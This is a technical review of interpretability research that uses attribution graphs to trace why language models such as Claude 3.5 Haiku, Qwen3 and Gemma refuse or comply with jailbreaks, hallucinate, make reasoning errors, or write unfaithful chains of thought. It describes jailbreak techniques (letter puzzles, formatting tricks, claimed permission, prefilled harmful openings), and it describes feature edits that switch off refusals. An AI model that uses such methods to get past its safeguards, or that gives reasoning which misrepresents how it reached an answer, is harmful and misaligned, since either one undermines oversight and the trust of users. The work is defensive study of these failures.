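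The value of a partial graph also depends on whether a simpler method would have suggested the same hypothesis. Researchers can often form a good guess by comparing a model's answers to well-chosen prompts. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks whether the model's internal activity represents a concept they chose in advance. The main argument for graphs is that they can reveal a concept nobody had in mind. This argument is stronger for strange behavior than for behavior with an obvious explanation.

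The joint study proposes using auditing games to settle whether attribution graphs are useful despite their error nodes. In these games, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or a piece of secret knowledge, and another team tries to discover it. The graphs would prove useful if researchers who had them found the secret more quickly or more often than researchers with other tools.

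## Tracing why a model complies with a jailbreak

The best-documented attempt to trace a jailbreak is a case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Their prompt gave the model a nonsense phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and told it to put the letters together, explain how to make what they spelled and answer immediately. The model wrote "BOMB", gave one sentence of general instructions, then wrote "However" and refused to go further. When the researchers asked directly how to make a bomb, the model refused from the first word.

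### How Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a direct request

Claude 3.5 Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I", so the researchers drew a graph for that token. In the direct request, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and other weapons. Combined with "make", these activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. The path then led to features for harmful requests and refusals in general, which promoted "I".

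The general features also contribute to many other refusals. Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, were active mostly on ordinary text. These fed into general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request and are active mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate dangers during pretraining, and that later training connects them to a shared representation of harmful requests.

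Dictionaries trained only on general text contained very few refusal features. Work on Gemma 2 2B may have the same problem, since the library's transcoders for that model come from its base version.

### Why the refusal came late

The researchers examined the jailbreak at several points in the answer. Percentages for feature activity are relative to each feature's level on the direct request.

| Point in the answer | Features related to harm | Chance of refusing |
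|---|---|---|
| Before "BOMB" | None that combine the letters into a word | Not reported |
| After "BOMB" | Two refusal-related features, at about 30% and 10% | Negligible |
| After "To make a bomb," | Two "making a bomb" features, at about 80% | About 5% |
| One word into the instructions | Not reported | About 30% |
| Start of the next sentence | Harmful-request features, which promote "However" | The model refused |

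The graph for "BOMB" shows that the model spelled the word without representing its meaning. Separate features extracted the first letter of each word in the phrase, and each promoted part of the output. The model had about a 10% chance of misspelling the word, for example as "BOMH", as one would expect if no feature represented the whole word.

That explains the first token but not the next few, because "BOMB" was already in the text by then. The graphs for these later tokens showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path toward a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had represented a bomb and a request for instructions but had not connected the two.

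To test this, they activated a "make a bomb" feature at the word "BOMB", at ten times the value it reached later in the answer. Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general had much less effect, raising the chance of a refusal to at most 6%. This difference supports the idea that the model had lacked a representation of the request to make a bomb, although a tenfold activation is far from the model's normal state.

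Once the model had begun giving instructions, the rules of grammar made it less likely to refuse. The researchers checked the other likely next words by hand and found that the model almost always continued its list until the end of the clause or sentence. When they told the model to leave out punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective.

Features that mark a new sentence therefore seemed to allow the model to refuse. When these features were switched off with attention patterns frozen, the model still refused, but usually without "However". It went on complying if attention was free to change. The features must affect the refusal largely by changing where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show.

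The account is also specific to its prompt. When the researchers replaced one word of the nonsense phrase with another word that started with the same letter, the model refused with high probability soon after "To make a bomb,".

### A refusal that ended in error nodes

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a related jailbreak that failed. The user spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to make one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Chen and Lindsey had chosen this prompt as a halfway point between the direct request and the successful jailbreak, and expected to find the same refusal circuit.

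The graph had no features specific to making a bomb. Features for "bomb" led directly to features for harmful requests, with almost no influence from the word "make". But the bomb feature alone could not explain the refusal, since it was even more active on a harmless question about detecting bombs, which the model answered. When Chen and Lindsey traced the earliest harmful-request features further back, they found mostly error nodes.

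The graph still led to a useful prediction that replacing "make" with "detect" should not change the answer, since "make" seemed to have little influence. The model did refuse the harmless version, and still began by saying it would not give advice about creating explosives. It also refused when the user simply asked how to detect a "B O M B". Further tests without graphs confirmed that the spaced letters made the model more likely to refuse, so the failed jailbreak had not brought the model closer to complying.

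Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spaced letters resemble jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training. They found no direct evidence for this, such as a feature for disguised text that feeds the harmful-request features. Such a mechanism may be in the error nodes, where the graph could not show it.

### Graphs of refusal and compliance in small open models

Few people have published similar graphs for the small open models, but the security company Zenity has done so for three. Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* covers Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and its *Appendix* covers Qwen3 1.7B. Both give replacement scores for the unpruned graphs. The last column below is 1 minus that score, which is the share of each answer that starts at error nodes.

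| Model | Request | Model's answer | Replacement score | Completeness score | Influence from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | Phishing email, with a jailbreak | Complied | 0.60 | 0.87 | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B | Politically sensitive question inside a document | Partly refused | 0.45 | 0.87 | 55% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Cyberattack, with a claim of permission | Partly complied | 0.28 | 0.79 | 72% |
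| Qwen3 1.7B | Phishing email | Refused | 0.33 | 0.83 | 67% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | The same, with a formatting instruction added | Complied | 0.35 | 0.84 | 65% |

In all four Qwen3 graphs, more than half of the influence on the answer has no traceable cause. The replacement scores are far below the score of about 0.8 that *CLT-Forge* reports for its own transcoders, although the models and prompts differ. The author also picked these graphs from many because they suggested further research, so they may not be typical.

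The Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B graphs have the same completeness score but very different replacement scores. If errors compound as described earlier, the influence passes through about 3.7 steps in the Gemma graph and 5.7 in the Qwen3 graph. Qwen3 4B has 36 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, so longer paths are a plausible explanation for the difference in replacement scores.

In the Gemma graph, features related to security and illegal activity were active even though the model wrote the phishing email. The post suggests monitoring such features to find suspicious conversations. It doesn't report an intervention on this prompt, so it is unclear why these features didn't produce a refusal.

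The pair of phishing requests to Qwen3 1.7B comes closer to a controlled comparison. The model refused the first version. It complied when the user added a few words about the format of the answer. Zenity Labs traced the difference between the logits of "Certainly" and "I" on both prompts and tested features from the refusal graph:

- A feature that promotes "I" opposed "Certainly" most strongly. Reversing its sign lowered the probability of "I" from 91.8% to 6.2% and made "Certainly" the most likely token, at 59.0%. The model then complied.
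- Reversing a "regret" feature, which feeds the "I" feature, also produced compliance.
- Reversing a "say sorry" feature changed nothing, nor did reversing an unlabeled feature with a strong edge to the "I" feature.
- Two other features, labeled "disclaimer & copyright" and "declare", had an effect only when both were reversed.

The failed interventions show that not every change removed the refusal. However, strongly suppressing a group of features labeled "assistant: ok" also made the model comply, although the label suggests that they support compliance. The label may be wrong, or a large change to any of several groups may be enough to disrupt the refusal. Making equally large changes to randomly chosen features would help distinguish these explanations.

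The experiments identify some features that carry a refusal, but they don't show how the formatting instruction prevented one. That instruction was the only difference between the prompts, and the second graph contained features for lists and bullet points on its words. The model still complied when the author reversed these features.

Error nodes were a more direct obstacle in the cyberattack request. That prompt included an earlier refusal by the assistant that began with "I", and the graph connected that "I" to the one at the start of the new answer. The path ran through a group of features on the earlier "I", then a feature that nobody could label, then several features at the last position. Strengthening the unlabeled feature produced a firm refusal, but strengthening the group that feeds it only added disclaimers.

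The unlabeled feature also received much of its input from error nodes around the earlier "I", which may explain the weak result. The author adds that changing this feature can flip the answer, but this doesn't prove that the feature is a real step in the process. It may only be correlated with the true path through the error nodes.

The experiment on Qwen3 4B concerned political censorship rather than dangerous help, but it also found some features that promoted refusal and others that promoted answering. Strengthening a "regret" group of features turned a partial refusal into an outright one, while strengthening five features on the word "OK" in the prompt led to a full answer.

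No comparable graph of a refusal appears to exist for Llama 3.2 1B, so the error share of such a graph is unknown. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports groups of features behind a harmful-advice jailbreak in a larger open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Finding refusal features across many prompts

A feature that matters on one prompt may not matter on another, so *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined attribution graphs from 100 harmful prompts to find refusal features in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. It used Google DeepMind's cross-layer transcoder for that model.

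Earlier methods usually look for features that are much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but such a feature may only represent the topic. A chemistry feature, for example, could be very active on dangerous questions without helping the model refuse them. Kim and colleagues instead rank features by their total influence on the tokens that begin refusals and compliant answers. They chose prompts on which the model gave substantial probability to both kinds of token, so that a single graph would contain paths to each.

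To test the ranking, they changed the top feature and used a safety classifier to measure how often the model gave harmful answers on four sets of test prompts. The average rate rose from 6.7% to 57.4%. The paper's abstract gives both figures, but the first is the rate with no attack. The best competing method, which selects features by activation, reached 41.4%. On a separate 0-to-5 harmfulness rating, the scores were 2.90 and 1.37.

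So ranking features by circuit influence produced a more effective feature than this activation-based method did. The ranking may not explain the whole gap, because the activation-based method takes its features from a sparse autoencoder instead of a transcoder. A fair test would compare the two rankings using the same transcoder, the same prompts and the same change to the selected features.

Influence ignores signs, so the ranking also doesn't show whether a feature supports refusal or compliance. The experiment shows that the top feature helps the model refuse.

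Kim and colleagues describe graphs whose only nodes are features and logits. Without error nodes, we can't compute a replacement score or tell how much of the refusal the transcoder missed. Leaving them out can also change how features rank. Suppose two nodes each have an influence of 0.5 on a refusal. Feature X supplies 10% of the first node's input, and error nodes supply the rest. Feature Y supplies half of the second node's input, and error nodes supply the other half. X then has an influence of 0.05 through the first node, and Y has an influence of 0.25 through the second. If we remove the error nodes and rescale each node's remaining input shares to sum to 1, both features have an influence of 0.5.

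The success rates come from the model's answers, so they don't depend on the graph being complete. They show that one feature can have a large effect on refusals in this model, but not that the feature accounts for most of the mechanism or that prompt-based jailbreaks work by suppressing it.

### Comparing graphs with and without an attack

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (July 2026), Wagle, Uddin and colleagues studied that last question in Llama-2-7B-chat, a 32-layer instruction-tuned model. They trained their own per-layer transcoders with 4,096 features each and compared graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each pairing a harmless "clean" prompt with an attack prompt. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

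They tested four measures of the difference between the two graphs. Graph deviation is the share of features without a match in the other graph. Safety suppression counts features that lose at least half their activity under attack, and attack emergence counts newly active ones. The fourth, path rerouting, compares the strength of the 20 strongest paths in the clean graph with their strength in the attack graph:

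$$R(p) = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}}(p) - A_{\text{clean}}(p)|}{A_{\text{clean}}(p)}$$

Here $A(p)$ is the product of the edge weights along path $p$. If a path has a strength of 0.4 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the attack, its score is 0.75. The table shows how each measure correlated with attack success.

| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
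| Safety suppression | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |

Only path rerouting has a significant p-value, which stays just below 0.05 after a correction for testing four measures. Wagle and colleagues write that its interval is the only one that excludes zero, but the intervals for graph deviation and safety suppression also exclude zero. They conclude that successful jailbreaks route the computation around the model's safety mechanisms rather than switching them off.

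"Rerouting" here covers any change in a path's strength, and the measure doesn't identify a safety mechanism or a path around one. A path that weakens to nothing scores 1, so the average of 1.49 for one successful attack means that some of the clean prompt's paths became much stronger or changed sign.

The comparison also changes both the topic and the harmfulness of the request. In one pair, the clean prompt asks about cooking, and the attack moves from cooking through chemistry to a question about explosives. The graphs would probably differ even if the final question were harmless, because the topic had changed. It would be better to compare the attack with a prompt that has the same structure but ends in a safe chemistry question, or with the same harmful request in plain words.

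The graphs have serious gaps. The main analysis covers only the first 6 of the 32 layers. Edges connect features only at the same token position, so the graph can't follow information from a word in the request to the position where the answer begins. The transcoders are also narrow, with 4,096 features each, or one per dimension of Llama-2-7B-chat's residual stream, whereas sparse dictionaries often have at least 32 per dimension.

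Without error terms, Wagle and colleagues' transcoders match the original model worse than random guessing would, as measured by KL divergence. Their divergence was 46.96, while giving all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary the same probability would produce about 10 at most, measured in the usual direction. Wagle and colleagues say that the transcoders reproduce the model almost perfectly, with a divergence of 0.0014, but this figure includes the error terms, which guarantee a near-perfect match.

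The paper has no replacement score, so the share of influence from error nodes is unknown. It does report how much of the variance in each MLP's output the transcoders explain:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 97.5% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 21.2% | 89.5% | 44.0% |

These figures contradict the paper's statement that every layer exceeds 98%. They also weaken its defense of the main result. When the researchers extended the graphs to 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. They attribute this to poor transcoders in layers 3 and 5 to 10, but the original analysis also included layers 3 and 5. The rerouting values for the same 30 pairs had almost no correlation between the two versions (−0.059).

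Wagle and colleagues ran 500 more pairs of clean and attack prompts. Of the attacks, 42 succeeded, but rerouting was exactly zero for every pair. The two prompts in each pair had unrelated topics, so their graphs shared no paths to compare. The researchers consider this a limit of the measure, not evidence against their explanation. The original finding still has not been replicated, and it rests on four successful attacks.

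For each of the four successful attacks, the researchers switched off the three features that had gained the most activity, but the model never returned to refusing. They take this as a sign that an attack's effects are spread over many features, but the experiment can't distinguish this from the possibility that they chose the wrong features. Activity is a poor guide to influence, and these three features accounted for only about 15% of the new activity.

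### What one token's graph shows about a long answer

All of these graphs explain the probability of a single next token or the contrast between a few candidates. A harmful answer may have hundreds of tokens. The probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor for each:

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer. An attribution graph explains one factor and treats everything to the left of $y_t$ as given, including words the model wrote itself. Suppose a model starts with "Sure" and gives a harmful detail 50 tokens later. The graph for that detail may trace back to "Sure" as an input token, but the analyst needs a second graph to see why the model wrote "Sure".

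Linking graphs in this way also compounds their errors. If each graph has a replacement score of 0.60, and all the traceable influence in the later graph passes through "Sure", only about 36% of the influence (0.60 × 0.60) can be traced back to the user's request.

For many jailbreaks, the first token is still a good place to start, because a model that refuses usually does so at the beginning of its answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models whose answers already began with part of a harmful reply. On one set of harmful requests, 25 such tokens reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in the models shown. After 500 tokens, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets.

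The first token can also be uninformative. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "BOMB" as the solution to a spelling puzzle, so the graph for that output had little to do with a decision to comply. Qwen3 1.7B began its partly compliant answer with "I understand", which has the same first token as many refusals. In Wagle and colleagues' study, an attack counted as successful although the answer began "As a responsible and ethical AI language". The researchers recorded only ten tokens at first, and found that longer versions continued with technical content.

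A practical approach is to measure the probability of a refusal at each position and draw graphs where it changes sharply. In the Haiku case, these positions would be the first words of the instructions and the start of the next sentence. A graph explains the probabilities of the possible tokens, but not which one the model sampled. After "To make a bomb,", the model had about a 5% chance of continuing with "I" and refusing, and the graph up to that point would have been identical if it had.

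Even a full set of attribution graphs for one answer would not explain a jailbreak method in general. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" in the joint study.

A graph drawn in the middle of an answer can also miss information that is present in the model but isn't affecting its output. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect harmful conversations from a model's internal activity. At the last generated token, the classifiers had more trouble separating harmful from harmless answers as the answers grew longer. They were over 99.5% accurate when the researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn and read the activity there. In most of the well-aligned models tested, inserting this marker partway through a harmful answer also raised the refusal rate above 95%. A graph of the harmful text may therefore show no path toward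 refusal even though the model would refuse at the start of a new turn.

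## Tracing hallucinated claims and reasoning errors

A jailbreak succeeds when a model fails to refuse. Some hallucinations may have a similar cause, because a model that makes up a fact has failed to say it doesn't know. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced this failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku and proposed a mechanism for it.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it did not know. The model answered "basketball" for Jordan and declined to answer for Batkin. The two graphs suggested the following mechanism:

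1. Features that are active on almost any question to an assistant activate "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Other features supply the answer itself.
3. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place, and features for unknown names strengthen it.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features or the "unknown name" features had the same effect.

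This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name seems to have activated enough "known answer" features to suppress the default, although the model could not recall one of his papers. This explains why the model answered, but not why it gave that title.

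### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Researchers had already found part of this mechanism in small open models, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of attribution graphs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B and 9B handle the names of basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

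For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the difference:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75 for known names. Reversing the subtraction gives its score for unknown names. Scores rose through the early layers and leveled off around layer 9. To find general features, the researchers chose those with the highest minimum score across the four types of name.

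The best "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented movie title "20 Angry Men", while the best "known" feature was active on the correct versions of both. The features also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The SAEs came from the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues tested the features in the instruction-tuned one, where refusals can occur. They added a feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn:

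$$x_{new} = x + \alpha d$$

On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, while adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. The size of these changes, $\alpha$, was about twice the length of the residual stream vector, which is far outside normal activity, so the researchers made equally large changes along ten random feature directions for comparison. When they edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

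These results only partly fit the Claude account, in which the model declines by default and familiar names suppress the refusal. If Gemma 2 2B worked that way, the "known" direction should have greatly reduced refusals, and the unmodified model should have refused most questions about unknown names. But the unmodified model refused only some of them, and the "unknown" direction had a larger effect than the "known" direction. Gemma may therefore answer by default and refuse when it detects an unfamiliar name.

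Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" direction weakens the attention of heads that normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. An attribution graph with frozen attention would not show this weakening, so a graph of a false claim in Gemma could show that the right fact never reached the answer, but not that an "unknown" feature had blocked it.

### Why a base model may lack the default

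In ordinary text, a sport almost always follows the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", so a base model trained to continue such text will name one rather than decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 technical report, which says that examples encouraging refusals improved the instruction-tuned model's factual accuracy.

A base model can still have features that recognize names, because detecting whether it has facts to recall helps it predict text. On this view, instruction tuning connects these existing features to a new refusal behavior. Ferrando and colleagues' results support this, since directions from the base model's SAEs controlled refusals in the tuned model. They did not trace the connection itself, so it is unclear whether it runs through a "can't answer" default like Claude's.

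This affects which small models researchers can use to answer the question. The *circuit-tracer* transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B were trained on base models. A graph of the base model might contain "unknown name" features, but its likely next tokens would probably not include a refusal. If a researcher used the same transcoders on the instruction-tuned version, any "can't answer" features learned during tuning might end up in the error nodes, so a missing default pathway in that graph would be weak evidence that the model lacks one.

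Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are better candidates because they have transcoders for instruction-tuned models. Gemma 3 also has transcoders for the matching base models, so a researcher could check whether "can't answer" features appear only after tuning. A suitable test would ask the model about one familiar name and one invented name, and trace the difference between the logits of a refusal and a guess. The "can't answer" features should be inactive for the familiar name, so the researcher would have to add them to that graph by hand.

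### Detecting wrong reasoning steps from the shape of a graph

Other researchers look for signs of error that many graphs share, instead of interpreting individual graphs. They calculate statistics from thousands of graphs and train a classifier on these statistics to predict whether the model made a mistake. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduced this approach, called circuit-based reasoning verification.

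They studied chains of thought, the written steps a model produces before its final answer, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained per-layer TopK transcoders for it, with 131,072 features per layer, of which 128 are active at a time. Further training on chat data did not consistently improve the results. They used *circuit-tracer* to draw one graph for each reasoning step, pruned it, and calculated three groups of statistics:

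- **Overall statistics:** the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain it is.
- **Node statistics:** the influence and activation of features, their distribution over the layers, and the influence of error nodes.
- **Shape statistics:** the number and strength of edges, how far influence passes through a few central nodes, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

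One of the shape statistics is density, the share of possible edges that are present:

$$\rho = \frac{|E|}{|V|(|V| - 1)}$$

A graph with 50 nodes and 245 edges has a density of 245 / 2,450 = 0.1. The classifier, which combines many small decision trees, receives these numbers but not the feature labels.

The tasks were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The researchers kept only the steps up to the first mistake in each solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation based on a wrong number should count as correct. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one (50% for guessing).

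| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 54.4% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

The best baselines use only the model's output probabilities or logits. The probes are classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, averaged over each step. They are the most relevant comparison because they test whether a graph adds information beyond the activations it is built from. But they barely beat guessing, and on two of the three tasks they worked best on the token embeddings, which are the input to the first layer. A stronger probe might narrow the gap.

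Even on arithmetic, the classifier would flag 37% of the correct steps if it were set to catch 95% of the mistakes. In 1,000 steps with 12 mistakes, it would flag about 11 wrong steps and 366 correct ones.

The main results use a graph drawn at the last token of a step, when the mistake is already in the text. This graph explains what the model will write next, so it can contain signs of the mistake without containing its cause. Graphs drawn at the end of the previous step gave an AUROC of 86.0% for arithmetic, 68.7% for Boolean expressions and 70.3% for GSM8K, so some of the signal is present before the mistake is written.

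The classifier transferred poorly between tasks:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the best baseline, even though both tasks involve calculation. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy. The statistics therefore seem to capture signs of error specific to each task rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning.

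### Correcting two calculations

Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair mistakes that the classifier had flagged. Given the expression (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the remaining 7. The researchers found a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer of 147.

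In the other case, the model had to negate 41 but subtracted it from −1 and got −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These experiments show that the chosen features can change the next step. However, the first experiment provides little evidence about the cause of the error, because a last-layer feature acts directly on the next token. Switching off a feature that promotes multiplication makes the model less likely to write a multiplication, regardless of why it multiplied too early. Explaining the error would require tracing that feature's inputs to find out why the model did not evaluate the parentheses first.

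The researchers call this part of the study exploratory and report no success rate. To judge the method as a repair tool, readers would need to know how many flagged mistakes such changes correct, how many correct steps they turn into errors, and how often changing random features works just as well.

### Wrong lines of code in Gemma 2 2B

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to code written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. It used Google's per-layer transcoders for the base model and drew a graph for each line of code with *circuit-tracer*. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, which the team also translated into Java and C++. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each line was correct. Zheng Zhao, who led the reasoning study, is one of the paper's two lead authors.

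The table again gives the AUROC. The last column shows the results of classifiers trained on a different language.

| Language | Labeled lines | Wrong lines | CodeCircuit | Best baseline | Trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,447 | 18.4% | 79.9% | 51.4% | 55.4% (Java), 53.2% (C++) |
| Java | 3,126 | 38.3% | 68.1% | 57.5% | 62.2% (Python), 58.7% (C++) |
| C++ | 3,423 | 33.2% | 72.2% | 59.1% | 59.3% (Java), 57.1% (Python) |

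He and colleagues describe the transfer between languages as robust, but they compare it with only one baseline, the probability of the most likely token. Most of the gains over the best baseline for each language are small, and the classifier trained on Python does worse than that baseline on C++. They also don't compare against a trained probe, so their results can't show whether the graph is more useful than the model's raw activity.

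The classifier could also do well partly by estimating how far into the program a line is. Once a line breaks the task's requirements, GPT-4o is instructed to mark every later line as wrong, even if the line itself is fine. Lines near the end of a program are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong. They also come after more text, which adds active features and error nodes to the full graph, and the classifier receives the total number of active features.

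This might also explain why the AUROC for Python rose from about 80% to almost 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues attribute the rise to richer internal activity in longer programs. A baseline that uses only the line number would help distinguish between these explanations.

The two studies also differ in how errors cluster. Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics in two dimensions and found that wrong steps formed a dense group inside a wider spread of correct ones. The study by He and colleagues found the reverse, with correct lines grouped inside a wider spread of wrong ones, although they call this consistent with the earlier result. Mistakes in reasoning and code may not share a common pattern.

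He and colleagues describe one correction in detail. In a binary search, which finds a value by repeatedly halving a sorted list, the model wrote `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, an error that can make the program loop forever. They traced the error to a middle-layer feature that they interpret as a "greedy matching" habit. When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. As with the arithmetic cases, a single success shows that the feature can affect the line but gives little support for the "greedy matching" label.

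### Detecting unfaithful chains of thought

A chain of thought can reach the right answer and still misrepresent how the model got there. For example, a model might retrieve a familiar answer at once and then write a plausible derivation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) presents a detector for such cases. It uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the transcoders from the reasoning study.

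The detector, CIE-Scorer, does not use a fixed list of graph statistics. It works in four steps:

1. In each sentence, it selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. It draws an attribution graph restricted to those tokens, and a neural network converts the graph into a vector.
3. It makes a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activity at layer 15.
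4. It links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, and measures the distance between them.

A large distance means the chain of thought is probably unfaithful. Shen and colleagues tested the detector on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought that people labeled as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the detector's accuracy.

| Dataset | Subject | CIE-Scorer | Best method without graphs | Circuit-based verification |
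|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | Logic | 69.0% | 57.5% | Ran out of memory |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| AQuA | Algebra | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| HLE-Bio | Biology and medicine | 78.0% | 70.2% | Ran out of memory |

Another table in the paper swaps the detector's results for AQuA and HLE-Bio, so these two rows are less certain. Selecting tokens roughly halved peak memory use compared with the earlier method, which let the detector handle the longer texts.

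The detector's performance varied widely when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. When trained on HLE-Bio and tested on LogicQA, it reached 104% of the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) it got when trained on LogicQA itself. In most transfers to or from AQuA, it reached less than half of the score it got when trained on the test dataset. Shen and colleagues did not try to correct the unfaithful reasoning.

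They describe the distance as a mismatch between the reasoning on display and the computation behind it. But training makes this distance follow the human labels. For a chain with distance $s$, the training loss is

$$L = (1 - y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\, m - s)$$

where $y$ is 1 for unfaithful chains and 0 for faithful ones, and $m$ is the smallest distance wanted for an unfaithful chain. The first term pulls the two networks together when people have labeled a chain faithful, and the second pushes them apart otherwise. The distance would separate the two groups to some extent even if it relied on a feature of the writing that has nothing to do with the model's real computation.

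The "external" side of the comparison also comes from the model's internal activity, not from the text alone. The people who labeled the chains could not see the computation, so they judged faithfulness from visible signs. The detector may predict their judgments well, but this does not establish how the model reached its answers.

### Error nodes as predictors

Both studies that use graph statistics include error nodes among their predictors. Zhao and colleagues use the total and average influence of error nodes. He and colleagues use both of these and the number of error nodes left after pruning. They also define a ratio that compares the influence of error nodes with that of features:

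$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{errors}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|}{\sum_{u \in \text{features}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|}$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$. If the edges from error nodes add up to 6 and those from features add up to 4, the ratio is 1.5. Shen and colleagues list only input, feature and output nodes in their graphs and do not mention error nodes.

He and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign that the model is relying on "opaque heuristics" instead of a proper algorithm. That does not follow, because the model may be running a proper algorithm that the transcoder never learned. This is a real possibility in their experiment because they used base-model transcoders on an instruction-tuned model.

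The size of the error nodes could still help predict mistakes. If a problem has unusual wording, for example, the transcoders may reproduce the model's activity badly because they saw little similar text in training, and the model may get the answer wrong for the same reason. A classifier could learn that a large share of error indicates a likely mistake. This warning would be useful, but it would not help locate the faulty step, because the signal comes from the part of the graph that has no interpretation.

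Neither paper measures how much its classifier depends on error nodes. Zhao and colleagues removed each group of statistics in turn on the arithmetic task. The AUROC fell from 92.5% to 88.3% without the node statistics, to 89.6% without the overall statistics and to 90.9% without the shape statistics. Removing the node statistics caused the largest drop, but these include both the influence of error nodes and the activations of ordinary features. A direct test would train one classifier on error-node statistics alone and another on all the other statistics. A third classifier, trained only on text length and the model's confidence, could show how much the graphs add.

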